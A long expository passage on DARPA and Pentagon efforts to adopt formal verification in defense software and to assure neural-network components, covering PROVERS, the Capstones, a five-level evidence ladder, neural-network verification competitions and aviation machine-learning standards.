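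DARPA spent its money as if inadequate tools were the main obstacle to adopting formal methods. Under the Cyber Assured Systems Engineering (CASE) program, Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins, continued the HACMS work on modeling a system's architecture and generating code from the model. ARCOS concerned certification evidence. V-SPELLS dealt with large legacy programs, which are hard to verify because formal methods work best on software designed with proofs in mind, as the National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) explains.

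PROVERS, which began in 2024, is for engineers with no training in formal methods. *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)* (Cofer, 2024) shows why DARPA thought this necessary, using a 2022 comparison of large technology companies and defense contractors. The technology companies have skilled staff, plenty of money and control over how they build software. Defense contractors have a greater need for assurance but struggle to recruit specialists, and the tools are often fragile and don't fit their existing processes.

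DARPA's *PROVERS* describes a 42-month program in which some teams develop tools and others supply platforms for testing them. A red team attacks the results, and a separate federally funded research center measures them. The tools have to work inside a development pipeline, which automatically builds and tests software whenever a programmer submits a change. Proofs have to be updated as the software changes. The Defense Department's current software policy requires programs to deliver working software at least once a year.

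INSPECTA is the PROVERS team that Collins leads, with four universities and two companies, DornerWorks and Proofcraft. Its engineers are meant to work as follows:

1. An engineer models the system's components and connections and writes a contract for each component. AGREE checks the contracts, as it did in HACMS, but now repeats the check whenever someone submits a change and emails the engineer if it fails.
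2. HAMR, a tool from Kansas State University, generates the code that connects the components, configures seL4 to match, and translates the contracts into the programming language.
3. A programmer writes each component in Rust, a language whose compiler prevents most memory errors. A verification tool called Verus tries to prove that the code satisfies its contract and reports any failure in terms of the source code.
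4. HAMR also turns the contracts into automatic tests and runtime monitors, which can cover parts that nobody has proved.

Generating the connections and the contracts from one model should make mismatches like the quadcopter's buffer error less likely.

Proofcraft, whose staff include several of seL4's original verifiers, is trying to make the kernel's proof cheaper to maintain. Call the kernel configured for platform p K(p), and let C(p) be a list of conditions on that platform, such as the layout of its memory. Instead of proving each K(p) correct separately, the company wants to prove one theorem:

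for every platform p, if C(p) holds, then K(p) is correct

A tool would then extract the settings for a new circuit board and check C(p) without a proof expert. A different processor architecture would still need new proofs, but Proofcraft is separating out the parts of the proofs that all architectures share. The University of Kansas is working on machine learning to repair proofs after a change.

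As in HACMS, the researchers have an open platform and a military one. The open platform is the mission software of a small drone. The military platform is the mission computer Collins makes for the Army's Launched Effects, small drones launched from a tube on an aircraft or on the ground. Collins also changes the requirements during the project to test how well the tools handle changes.

Trustworthy Systems' *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)* sets a deadline of September 2027 for the University of New South Wales group to finish its part, a modular operating system on top of seL4. The group doesn't have to ensure that engineers with no background in formal methods can use the results until the last phase, which was due to start in September 2026. The claim that such engineers can use them is the one contractors care about most, and it has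 the least evidence so far.

There are some signs of progress. In a talk listed in the program of the seL4 Summit (2026), the annual conference of the kernel's users and developers, Galois describes verifying an Ethernet driver for a deployed system. Because the budget and schedule were tight, the company verified the existing C code with CN, a tool that matured considerably during PROVERS. But Galois specializes in this work, and it had to replace the calls to seL4 with stand-ins that had only minimal specifications.

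### The Capstones and the Accelerator

While PROVERS was trying to make the tools usable, DARPA's leaders were telling contractors that the tools were ready. In June 2025 Fisher, by then the director of DARPA's software research office, told a meeting of more than 300 people that she was offering them "tried-and-true technology", according to DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Colloquium convenes 300+ leaders* (2025). That description is fair for some of the tools. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the National Archives already use tools from a DARPA collection that includes generators of secure parsers, the parts of a program that interpret incoming data. It is much less clear that an ordinary contractor can prove mission software correct.

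DARPA started the Capstones, trials on operational platforms with each of the military services and NASA. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* says each will run for about 24 months and measure how much resilience the tools add, how long they take to adopt, and how much money and expertise they require. The findings will go into a guide for other programs. The services share the cost, so they have to decide whether the work is worth some of their own money.

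The first Capstone concerns the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone that General Atomics builds for the Air Force. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DARPA Calls on Industry to Assist With Improving, Strengthening DoD Cybersecurity* (2025) says the Air Force is "retrofitting" the aircraft. Oren Edwards, a chief engineer in the Air Force division responsible for the Reaper, described a more modest task in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software*. The tools will analyze past versions of the drone's software, from the user interface to the flight control commands, to show that they find flaws better than conventional testing.

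Old versions are useful for this because the Air Force can compare the tools' findings with the faults discovered later. But finding flaws in finished code differs from writing new code with a proof, so even a very good result would not show whether General Atomics could keep a proof up to date through years of new releases, or what that would cost.

The Accelerator is smaller. DARPA gives defense contractors seed money to work with tool developers for 18 months, and a red team attacks the software before and after that work. GrantExec's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* summarizes a solicitation with similar terms. Work was expected to start in December 2025, so final results may not appear before mid-2027. The awards are prototype agreements. US law allows the government to follow a successful prototype with a production contract, without a new competition if the first award was competitive.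 This gives contractors a better chance of a sale than HACMS did, but does not guarantee one.

The Accelerator's before-and-after design has a weakness, because software usually gets safer when people spend 18 months looking for its faults by any method. A fair trial would give another team the same time and money for conventional security work. The same problem affects the U.S. Army's *Correct by Construction for LSCOA*, which reports that a red team, after breaking in, could not make the MRZR, a light off-road vehicle, do anything its operator had not approved. This extends the HACMS result to another vehicle, but doesn't show that formal methods were the cheapest way to achieve it.

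### What the Pentagon reported in May 2026

Shull claims over 20 successful transitions of DARPA's technology to acquisition programs. He also reports that the department's acquisition office assessed a purchase involving formal methods in 2025 and found positive effects on cost, quality and schedule. He doesn't list the transitions, name the product or give any figures. A "transition" also isn't necessarily a purchase of verified software, because it can mean that a service took over a tool's development. DARPA describes tools that went to the services "for further development and operational deployment."

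The strategy was labeled "pre-decisional" in May. It is unclear whether the department has since issued a final version or will publish the assessment's data.

Shull lists four obstacles. Government and industry have too few experts, and people believe formal methods are too slow and expensive. No clear policy recognizes or rewards their use. Contractors find it hard to fit specialized tools, and the experts who run them, into ordinary development.

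He calls the belief about cost a misconception, which seems premature. He plans to collect data from the Capstones until 2028, and the department was still deciding how to measure cost-effectiveness against other approaches to security. A program manager who knew seL4's cost per line could reasonably worry about the expense.

The National Academies see the policy gap in both contracts and system approvals. A specification for a military system lists what the system must do, such as encrypting messages. Assurance is not a function, so it has no natural place on that list. The department can add assurance tasks to a contract's statement of work, but it has mostly asked for documents and tests. Before a system goes into full use, officials must grant it an authorization to operate. They look mainly at whether it has the right security features and whether its users follow good practices, so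 a contractor would get little credit for a proof.

Contractors at least say they want this to change. According to Shull, all the chief technology officers who took part in meetings in 2024 and 2025 supported stronger cyber resilience standards and demonstration upgrades of existing systems. This was easy to support, since the government would presumably pay for the upgrades. Shull still had to ask his audience how the government should specify such an upgrade, monitor the work and tell whether it had succeeded.

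### Five levels of evidence

Shull proposes five levels of formal methods. A program could start with light methods and move up when the need justified the higher cost. At each level, the contractor would deliver something concrete that the government can write into a contract. The levels may still change. In May 2026 DARPA published a request for information, *Levels of Resilience through Formal Methods* (2026), about matching levels of resilience to missions and costs, with responses due in June.

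An imaginary program shows how the ladder could work. It runs on a small reconnaissance drone, receives routes by radio and passes them to the autopilot. Each message starts with one byte giving the number of waypoints. Each waypoint takes 12 bytes, four each for latitude, longitude and altitude. The message ends with a 16-byte authentication code, which the ground station computes with a secret key. The program has room for 20 waypoints, or 240 bytes, but it copies the number given in the first byte before checking the authentication code. That number can be as high as 255, so anyone with a transmitter can make the program write 3,060 bytes into a 240-byte space.

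| Level | What the contractor delivers | Fault it could expose in the drone |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A description of the architecture, extracted automatically | A forgotten maintenance port that can also set routes |
| L2 | Automated descriptions of valid inputs at every interface | A message announcing 255 waypoints |
| L3 | A memory safety certificate for each module and for the whole system | A radio driver that overwrites the stored route |
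| L4 | Models, and proofs of stated properties | A route that reaches the autopilot without authentication |
| L5 | Specifications of functional correctness, with proofs of security against a defined threat model | An attacker who sends an old message again |

At L1, the description comes from the software instead of the designers' memory. In this example, it reveals a port that engineers used for testing and never disabled.

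At L2 the contractor describes what counts as a valid input, both at the port and at the radio. For the radio, the description includes

1 ≤ n ≤ 20 and message length = 1 + 12n + 16 bytes

The longest valid message is therefore 257 bytes. A parser generated from this description would reject the attacker's message before copying anything. But under Shull's wording, the contractor has to deliver only the description, so a careful buyer would also require evidence that the program enforces it.

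L3 covers memory errors in general. If the parser is in Rust, trying to store a twenty-first waypoint in a space for 20 stops the program instead of overwriting other data. But a C radio driver that shares the same memory could still overwrite the route, so the certificate has to cover the whole system as well as each module. Shull's informal goal for this level, "No data corruption, no data leakage", is more than memory safety can guarantee, because a memory-safe program can still broadcast its route unencrypted.

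At L4 the contractor proves particular properties. One for the drone might be:

if the autopilot receives a route, then some authenticated message contained that route

The proof fails until the developers close the maintenance port or require authentication there too. The buyer can rerun the finished proof, but should ask whether it covers the code or only the design, as in the Orange Book's A1 class. The property also doesn't rule out replay attacks, in which someone records a valid message and sends it again the next day. The drone would then fly the previous day's route without violating the property, because the message is authentic.

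L5 requires a specification of everything the program should do and a statement of what the attacker can do. Suppose the attacker can record, alter, delay and send radio messages but doesn't know the key and can't touch the drone. The developers must now prove that the drone never returns to a route older than the last one it accepted, but they can't. They add a four-byte counter to every message, include it when calculating the authentication code, and make the program accept only messages with a higher number than the last one it accepted. The program must remember that number when it restarts. The longest valid message grows to 261 bytes, so the developers also have to revise the L2 description. They can now prove the property, assuming that nobody can forge the authentication code without the key.

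This is a better basis for a contract than a demand for "security". Machines can check much of the evidence, so approval need not take as long as it did under the Orange Book. The weak point is L4, where someone has to choose which properties to prove, and a contractor could reach that level by proving something true but useless. The National Academies conclude that acquisition staff must learn to specify how much assurance each part of a system needs and to judge the evidence, and they recommend new training for program managers.

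Many programs would probably stop at L3, much as most computer makers stopped at C2 or B1. Shull marks a "natural boundary" for lightweight methods that many programs could use, and the ladder does not explicitly require proofs until L4. Stopping at L3 could still remove a lot of flaws. The National Academies cite Google's figures for Android, where memory errors fell from 76 to 24 percent of vulnerabilities over six years as developers moved to memory-safe languages. The drop came mostly from writing new code in these languages, which does not require proof specialists.

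### Immature tools or missing demand

There is good evidence that the tools held people back. On SHOLIS in the 1990s, according to the National Academies, the automatic prover could take hours or days on a single routine. Even the recent successes depended on experts, most of whom had or were pursuing a doctorate in a field related to verification. The National Academies say that formal methods have moved from research to "practical reality", but call the tools for some newer logics relatively primitive and expect the methods to remain difficult for the near future. If the Pentagon had demanded proofs in every contract in 2010, it would have run into the same shortage of people that the Orange Book's requirements did.

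But another customer was already buying verified software on a large scale. iFACTS, a system that helps British air traffic controllers predict conflicts between aircraft, went into service in 2011. It has 250,000 lines of SPARK, and the SPARK tools proved more than 150,000 proof obligations automatically in about three hours. The tools were therefore good enough for at least some large, new, safety-critical programs before HACMS began. iFACTS is much weaker evidence about verifying existing C and C++ programs, which nobody wrote with proofs in mind.

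The state of military cybersecurity also suggests that a lack of demand mattered. Cofer quotes a report by Congress's audit office, which found that testers took control of weapon systems using relatively simple techniques, partly because of poor password management and unencrypted communications. Remedies for those problems have existed for decades. If the department did not make its suppliers fix them, better proof tools alone would probably not have led it to insist on proofs.

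The department's rules do influence the suppliers they cover. A 2021 presidential order led to a rule requiring companies that sell commercial software to the government to attest that they follow secure development practices. The National Academies say this increased the number of companies using such practices. The rule exempts software that agencies develop themselves, and apparently also software that contractors write for the Pentagon. However, large vendors had followed these practices since the early 2000s, so the order shows that a mandate can spread a mature method, which is easier than spreading an immature one.

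Amazon adopted verification without any mandate. In 2024 it replaced the program that decides who may use its cloud customers' data and computers with a verified version, which handles more than a billion requests a second. Besides safety, its engineers wanted to be able to change the program quickly without breaking anything, and the new version also runs three times faster. Amazon operates the software, so it benefits directly from the savings. A defense contractor that the government reimburses for its costs may gain nothing by finishing sooner, and may even lose maintenance work. The government may therefore need to pay contractors explicitly for verification.

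A panel description from the seL4 Summit combines the two explanations into a deadlock, in which nobody invests in maturing the technology without a market, the market does not grow without a mandate, and authorities won't mandate an immature technology. MacKenzie and Pottinger described a similar deadlock in the market for A1 systems. If the description is right, DARPA can keep improving the tools without giving contractors a reason to use them.

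Accepting proofs as evidence may be easier than mandating them. June Andronick of Proofcraft reports in the same conference program that she persuaded the drafters of a European standard for operating systems to include formal verification as a way to reduce certain security risks. Before that, the maker of a verified system would still have had to produce weaker evidence, such as a scan of the source code for memory errors. The standard was not yet final. Like DO-333 in aviation, such a rule accepts proofs without requiring them. The Pentagon could similarly accept proofs in place of some of the evidence for an authorization to operate. Speeding up that authorization process is already one of the Capstones' goals.

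The evidence so far suggests that lack of demand better explains the limited use of formal methods in small, new, critical components. Immature tools explain more of it in old code and at contractors without specialists.

### Evidence that would settle it

The Capstones could test this if DARPA publishes the hours worked by contractors' own engineers separately from those worked by visiting specialists. If the engineers still need a specialist every time the code changes, the PROVERS tools are not ready. If they can maintain the proofs at an acceptable cost but the next contract doesn't require any, the problem is a lack of demand.

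The department could test this more directly by including L2 to L4 deliverables in a few competitive contracts, asking bidders to price each one separately, and giving credit for them when choosing the winner. Several credible bids at a modest extra cost would mean that suppliers could do the work but had lacked a customer. Few bids, or many requests for waivers, would suggest that the tools or the workforce were the obstacle. The department would have to test new components and old code separately, because the results may well differ.

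The National Academies recommend that DARPA send "formal methods engineers" into a small number of programs to build verified components themselves. This might well produce good software, but the results would be harder to interpret. DARPA would again be supplying the experts, so nobody would learn whether a contractor could do the work without them.

The department also already has useful evidence from its 20 or so transitions. For each one, it could publish what was proved, whether the proof still matches the version in use, and who has paid for it since DARPA's funding ended.

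## Assured Autonomy and guarantees for learned components

The proofs about seL4, SHOLIS and the Airbus routines all started from a specification of what the software should do. Nobody can write one for recognizing trucks, the task a neural network might be trained to do. The network's code is short and easy to specify. In each layer, it multiplies the inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to each sum. An engineer could prove this code correct and still not know whether the network recognizes trucks, because that depends on the weights. A training procedure adjusted those until the network did well on a collection of labeled pictures.

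Aviation's usual evidence fails for the same reason. The most common of the simple functions is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. In code, ReLU is a single decision repeated for each sum, and one picture will usually produce both outcomes, so a single test could come close to satisfying DO-178C's coverage rules. Tracing code to requirements doesn't work either. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides about a planned aviation standard, explains that a machine develops a learned model's low-level design, and that engineers can't trace this design directly to what the system needs to do.

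Proving that the network finds every truck would require a formula that determines which images show a truck, and anyone who could write that formula would not need the network. Researchers have therefore looked for narrower properties that they can state and prove, and for ways to keep a vehicle safe when the network is wrong.

### What DARPA asked for in 2017

DARPA announced its Assured Autonomy program in August 2017. *Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017), the program manager's briefing for prospective bidders, cites an estimate that establishing a self-driving vehicle's safety by ordinary testing would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. According to Neema, engineers can assure the safety of brakes controlled electronically by a driver's pedal, but not of a system that uses a neural network to monitor the road and brake to avoid collisions.

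The program's goal was "continual assurance", which DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* defines as assurance provided provisionally at design time, then monitored and updated as the system and its surroundings change. Older methods assumed that a system stops learning once in service. DARPA divided the work into design and verification tools, monitors that run during operation, assurance cases that change during operation, and vehicles for testing all of these.

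An imaginary aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera shows how they fit together. At design time, engineers might establish that

if the camera image resembles the training images, then the aircraft stays within two meters of the centerline

Neema calls this conditional evidence. A runtime monitor checks the condition many times a second. The onboard assurance case links the claim that the aircraft is safe to this evidence and to the monitor's latest result. If fog rolls in and the condition fails, this evidence no longer supports the claim, and the case needs other evidence, such as evidence that the aircraft can stop in time.

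Neema's briefing includes numerical targets, which it describes as illustrations. Bidders were to propose measures suited to their own methods.

| Measure | 2017 | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities describing the system's state | 10 or more | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Learned components in the system | none | 1–2 | 2–4 | 4–6 |
| Extra computing load from monitors | not applicable | 50% | 30% | 10% |
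| Pieces of conditional evidence in the case | not applicable | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | a tenth | a hundredth | a thousandth |

The target in the last row was the most ambitious, since a thousandth of the usual number of trials is between 10 and 100. By the reasoning Butler and Finelli applied to flight software, 100 trials without a failure show at 95 percent confidence only that the chance of failure per trial is below about 3 percent. Nearly all the confidence in the system would therefore have to come from proofs, simulation and monitors.

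### Trials on a taxiway, off road and under water

The program had three planned phases between 2018 and 2022. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the tests at the end of the first phase.

Boeing supplied a simulator and a small test aircraft that had to follow a taxiway's centerline and avoid obstacles. Researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and the company SGT added their tools. When the monitoring software detected an obstacle, the aircraft steered around it. When the camera was obscured or its image was noisy, the aircraft stopped until it could safely continue. In a related demonstration on Boeing's taxiing system, Collins Aerospace introduced a simulated defect into the learned component, and the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe.

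HRL, which had led the second team in HACMS, worked with the Army on an MRZR off-road vehicle. A learned component sorted laser-scanner readings into "ground" and "not ground" so that the vehicle could find obstacles. HRL wrote mathematical models of such components, proved safety properties of the models with a proof checker, and built a monitor that measures how far the real system departs from its model. Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an underwater vehicle that inspected equipment on the seafloor without a map. According to DARPA, the vehicle did in one mission what would normally take several.

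Much depends on how a monitor can tell that a picture is unusual. Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes the method that Vanderbilt tried on airport images and the undersea vehicle. Suppose engineers set aside 999 ordinary images that they did not use for training. A second network compresses each image and tries to reconstruct it, and the size of the error shows how strange the image is. During operation, the monitor computes the same error for each new image and then calculates

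p = (number of the 999 images with an error at least as large + 1) / 1,000

If only four of the 999 are as strange as the new one, p is 0.005. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever p is 0.01 or less will flag at most 1 percent of ordinary images, on average. With ten images a second, that could still mean a false alarm every ten seconds, so a practical monitor has to combine evidence from several images. The guarantee also covers only false alarms. The monitor would miss an image that misleads the steering network if the second network reconstructed that image well.

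After the alarm sounds, the vehicle must still be able to reach a safe state. If an aircraft taxis at five meters per second, takes half a second to react and slows by one meter per second each second, it travels 2.5 meters before braking and 12.5 meters while braking. The safety argument needs evidence that the alarm always comes at least 15 meters before anything the aircraft could hit. Engineers can verify the braking software with the older methods, but detecting the obstacle may depend on another learned component. An aircraft in flight also can't simply stop.

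The three trials showed that monitors could work on real vehicles, mostly against hazards the researchers had chosen. DARPA did not publish failure rates from these trials, so they don't show whether the program reduced the need for physical testing. The HACMS quadcopter faced a harsher test, because its attackers spent six weeks looking for weaknesses that its developers had not thought of.

### Proving something about a network

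The property that researchers most often prove is local robustness, meaning that small changes to a particular input don't change the network's answer. Write f(x) for the answer to an input x, which consists of the numbers x₁, x₂ and so on, and let ε be the largest change allowed in any of them. The network is locally robust at x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ such that |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

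A robustness proof for an image classifier shows that no slight change to the brightness of a picture's pixels can change the network's label, for example from "truck" to "tree". The label may still be wrong, in which case the proof shows that the network gives the same wrong label to every slightly altered version. Each proof covers only one picture.

A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is small enough to check by hand:

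y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Suppose the network reports an obstacle when y is greater than 0.7. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5, y is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, so it reports one. With ε = 0.1, x₁ can lie anywhere in [0.9, 1.1] and x₂ anywhere in [0.4, 0.6]. The fastest method, interval analysis, works out the range of each quantity in turn:

1. x₁ + x₂ lies in [1.3, 1.7].
2. x₁ − x₂ lies in [0.3, 0.7].
3. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged.
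4. y lies between 1.3 − 0.7 and 1.7 − 0.3, which is [0.6, 1.4].

Since 0.6 is below 0.7, this doesn't prove the property. But y can never be as low as 0.6, because the sum reaches its minimum of 1.3 only when x₁ is 0.9, and the difference reaches its maximum of 0.7 only when x₁ is 1.1. Interval analysis doesn't account for both using the same x₁.

An exact analysis keeps the formulas. Both ReLUs receive positive numbers, so

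y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂

which lies in [0.8, 1.2]. This proves that y is always greater than 0.7, and the network is robust at this input.

The example is easy because the sign of each ReLU's input is known. If x₂ can be as high as 1.0, x₁ − x₂ ranges from −0.1 to 0.7, so the second ReLU's input could have either sign. An exact analysis then has two cases. When x₁ is at least x₂, y is still 2x₂. When x₁ is smaller, the second ReLU gives zero and y is x₁ + x₂. In both cases y stays above 0.7, so the property still holds. But each additional ReLU whose input could have either sign can double the number of cases, so n of them can produce 2ⁿ. Ten can produce 1,024 cases, and 300 can produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

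Modern tools rarely check all of these cases. They first compute bounds written in terms of the inputs, like the formula 2x₂, and stop if these prove the property. Otherwise they split one undecided ReLU into its two cases, or divide the range of an input, and compute the bounds again. If the bounds prove the property in one branch, the tool can skip the remaining cases in that branch. This method, called branch and bound, can save a lot of work, but nobody knows how to make it fast for every network.

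One benchmark shows the difficulty by converting logic puzzles known as 3-SAT into ReLU networks. In each puzzle, the task is to determine whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies every condition. A verifier that answers the benchmark's question about the network also solves the puzzle. Computer scientists have looked for decades for a method that solves every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, and most think that none exists.

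### ACAS Xu and the verification competition

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe its 45 networks, which give advice on turning. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and about 13,000 parameters (weights and similar adjustable numbers). Its five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, and each of its five outputs is the score for one possible piece of advice.

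The inputs have a physical meaning, so engineers can write specifications that they could not write for image inputs. For example, they might require that the network never advise a left turn when another aircraft is close on the left. The benchmark has ten properties. Four apply to all 45 networks and the other six apply to one network each, which makes 186 problems. The first attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025 the organizers allowed 116 seconds for each problem, and three tools solved all 186. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found an input that violated it in the other 47, about a quarter of the total.

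The competition has taken place every year since 2020. Its purpose, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), is to compare the scalability and speed of verification methods. The table gives 2025 results for the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, which ran on a rented server with one graphics processor. "Solved" means the tool found a proof or a valid counterexample within the time limit.

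| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers with safety certificates | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |
| Image classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | up to about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

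The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is almost 2,000 times as large as the transformers, yet the tool solved every problem about it. Some of those problems allowed only a single pixel to change, and small changes leave few ReLUs undecided. The transformers are harder partly because they use more complicated functions than ReLU. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the transformer benchmark, also left out problems that a basic method could easily solve, so the result of 125 out of 200 understates how often a verifier would succeed on ordinary pictures. Even so, these transformers have two or three layers and classify only about 60 percent of pictures correctly. Large language models are also built on transformers, but are vastly bigger.

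The taxiing benchmark shows how researchers can state a property to verify when a network's input is a picture. They trained one network to generate camera views of a taxiway and attached it to the network that steers. The combined network takes the aircraft's distance from the centerline, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. A verifier can then prove that the steering stays close to a simple formula, which engineers can analyze by ordinary methods. Six tools solved all 60 problems. But the proofs cover only pictures that the first network can generate, which may not include, for example, a wet taxiway at sunset.

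The controllers in the first row come closest to a proof that a whole vehicle is safe. Each has a certificate, a second network that marks out a set of states. A verifier must show that every state in the set is safe and that the controller always moves the system from one state in the set to another. A system that starts in the set then stays safe. Bell and LaPadula used the same induction for their security rules. Half of the 12 certificates were wrong. The proofs also rely on a model of how the vehicle moves. The systems have at most six state variables, far fewer than the 100 that Neema gave as a target.

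### Verifiers that report false proofs

Neural-network verifiers are complicated programs, and some of their proofs are wrong. The α,β-CROWN team designed a benchmark of 50 problems, each with a hidden counterexample, so any reported proof would be false. In a competition that used the benchmark, a tool called CORA reported 18 proofs and another, NeuralSAT, reported 12. Both tools received points for these proofs under the competition's strict scoring. When the organizers allowed for a rounding difference of one millionth in the counterexamples, the false proofs counted as errors.

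NNV, a tool whose methods include one that gives only probabilistic guarantees, was affected more. Under the strict rule, it came first on the classifiers for 100 kinds of object, with 190 proofs. With the small tolerance, 19 of those were errors and its score fell to zero.

These tools usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. Bentley's proof of binary search had a similar gap. The organizers eventually want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Until they do, the buyer of a verified network has to trust the verifier, which is much larger than a proof checker.

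### What remained after the program

In 2020, after the first phase, Neema said that important work remained before the technologies could be "eligible for real-world deployment." The summary of *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* lists the program's later outputs, including tools, a planned release through the Pentagon's AI center, publications, workshops and a neural-network verification competition. The Pentagon's office for operational testing (DOT&E) was following the program in May 2022, according to its *Assured Autonomy* (2022). None of these accounts names a vehicle that entered service or a learned component that an authority certified.

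The research survived better than Digital's VAX kernel did. The Air Force's research office, the National Science Foundation and another DARPA program supported work on the 2025 competition. CEA-List and MathWorks, which have their own verification tools, paid for the computing. Engineers can also buy some of the results. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* guides users of its commercial engineering software through the collision-avoidance proofs. The company probably maintains this feature because it expects customers to want it, though they may want it for research rather than certification.

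### Aviation's rules for machine learning

Collins Aerospace blames certification for much of the delay in using such systems, because civil rules, which military buyers also refer to, assume that engineers can completely specify and verify a component before it operates. According to *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, in the trade magazine Military & Aerospace Electronics, AI already supports many airline operations but must meet the same standards as other flight-critical systems before it can do more than help people make decisions.

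SAE International, an American standards body, and EUROCAE, the co-publisher of DO-178C, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write guidance for machine learning. They will publish it as a single document with two names, ARP6983 and ED-324. Under the August 2025 draft, the first issue would cover only models trained on labeled examples and then frozen. It would apply only up to Level C, which leaves out the most critical software, and would not cover security or human factors.

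DARPA's Assured Autonomy was meant to keep evidence current while a system changed. The committee's draft instead forbids learning in service, so a deployed model can be approved or rejected like ordinary software. This suits authorities because an examiner can approve a fixed version more easily than an argument that will change later. Monitors would still be useful because the world can change even if the model doesn't. The draft also takes what it calls a performance-based approach, setting thresholds and acceptable error rates instead of relying on proof.

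Some useful components fit within these limits. For the competition, Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last. Engineers can specify, for instance, that the estimate must move in the right direction when the sensor readings change. Six tools solved all 62 problems about these networks. Maintenance is also a sensible place to begin, because people can inspect the part before the aircraft flies.

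The first round of voting on the standard, which ended in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments. The committee hoped to publish the standard in June 2026 but does not appear to have done so by early October. EUROCAE lists drafts of supporting information for the standard and of a study of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), both due in June 2027.

European regulators are writing rules at the same time. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025. They cover assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not yet responded. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular fields of aviation. In June, EASA also extended its separate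 concept paper to reinforcement learning and more advanced automation. Manufacturers still lack settled rules for certifying a learned component for a critical function.

### AI Quantified and the civil programs

Assured Autonomy dealt mostly with networks that each did one job. A foundation model, such as a large language model, can do many jobs, and its users often don't know in advance which ones it will do well. In 2024 DARPA announced a program on this problem, AI Quantified (AIQ). Its program manager, Patrick Shafto, thinks the problem "all boils down to math," according to DARPA (2024). DARPA conceded in its solicitation that methods for guaranteeing what an AI system can and can't do "do not currently exist."

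DARPA's *AIQ* criticizes evaluators for giving AI systems quizzes designed like those for people, although a system may answer differently if someone merely rewords a question. If a model answers 3,000 randomly chosen questions without a mistake, we can say with 95 percent confidence that its error rate on questions from the same source is below about 0.1 percent. This bound doesn't cover questions from a different source, which military users will certainly ask. *AIQ* calls for guarantees about generalization, meaning how results on one set of questions carry over to others.

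The program assigns theory and testing to different groups. One group of teams develops mathematical theories that predict what transformer models will do. Kitware, a software company, builds tools to compare these predictions with the behavior of full-scale models. Kitware's *Advancing the Science of Foundation Model Performance at ICML 2026* (2026) reports that recent work in the program uses AI to translate the theories into Lean so that a machine can check their proofs.

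Such a proof would differ from seL4's because Lean can confirm that a prediction follows from a theory's assumptions, but not that a particular model satisfies them. Researchers have to test that by experiment, as they would a theory in physics. The guarantee would be conditional, like the claim about the taxiing aircraft. It could still be valuable if the assumptions were easy to check and the theory often predicted failures correctly. In August 2026, Kitware still described it as difficult to predict when a frontier model will fail.

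In its SAFRON project, which Military & Aerospace Electronics describes in *Wanted*, DARPA has also asked for ways to assure robots that use foundation models. Robots are in some ways easier to prove things about than chatbots, because engineers can specify that a robot must not hit a person and can put a monitor between the model and the motors.

Civilian money has supported similar research. In 2023, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university science, and Open Philanthropy began the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program. It paid for academic research on safety guarantees for systems that learn, without the aim of producing a military vehicle. Civil and defense funding have since moved closer together. NSF's *AI Forge* describes a joint program with DARPA on understanding how models work internally, controlling them and making them resist attack. DARPA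 (2026) says the program will give university researchers access to computing and models on the scale of those at frontier companies, and that it will serve the priorities of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, among others.

### Does assurance mainly speed up deployment?

DARPA openly wants more autonomous systems in military use. It lists the lack of guarantees among the obstacles to deployment, and says that relying heavily on human operators "severely limits operational gains." Neema quotes the Pentagon's Defense Science Board, which warned that without trust "autonomous systems will not be adopted." The AIQ solicitation mentions enhancing "the warfighting capabilities of the Joint Force."

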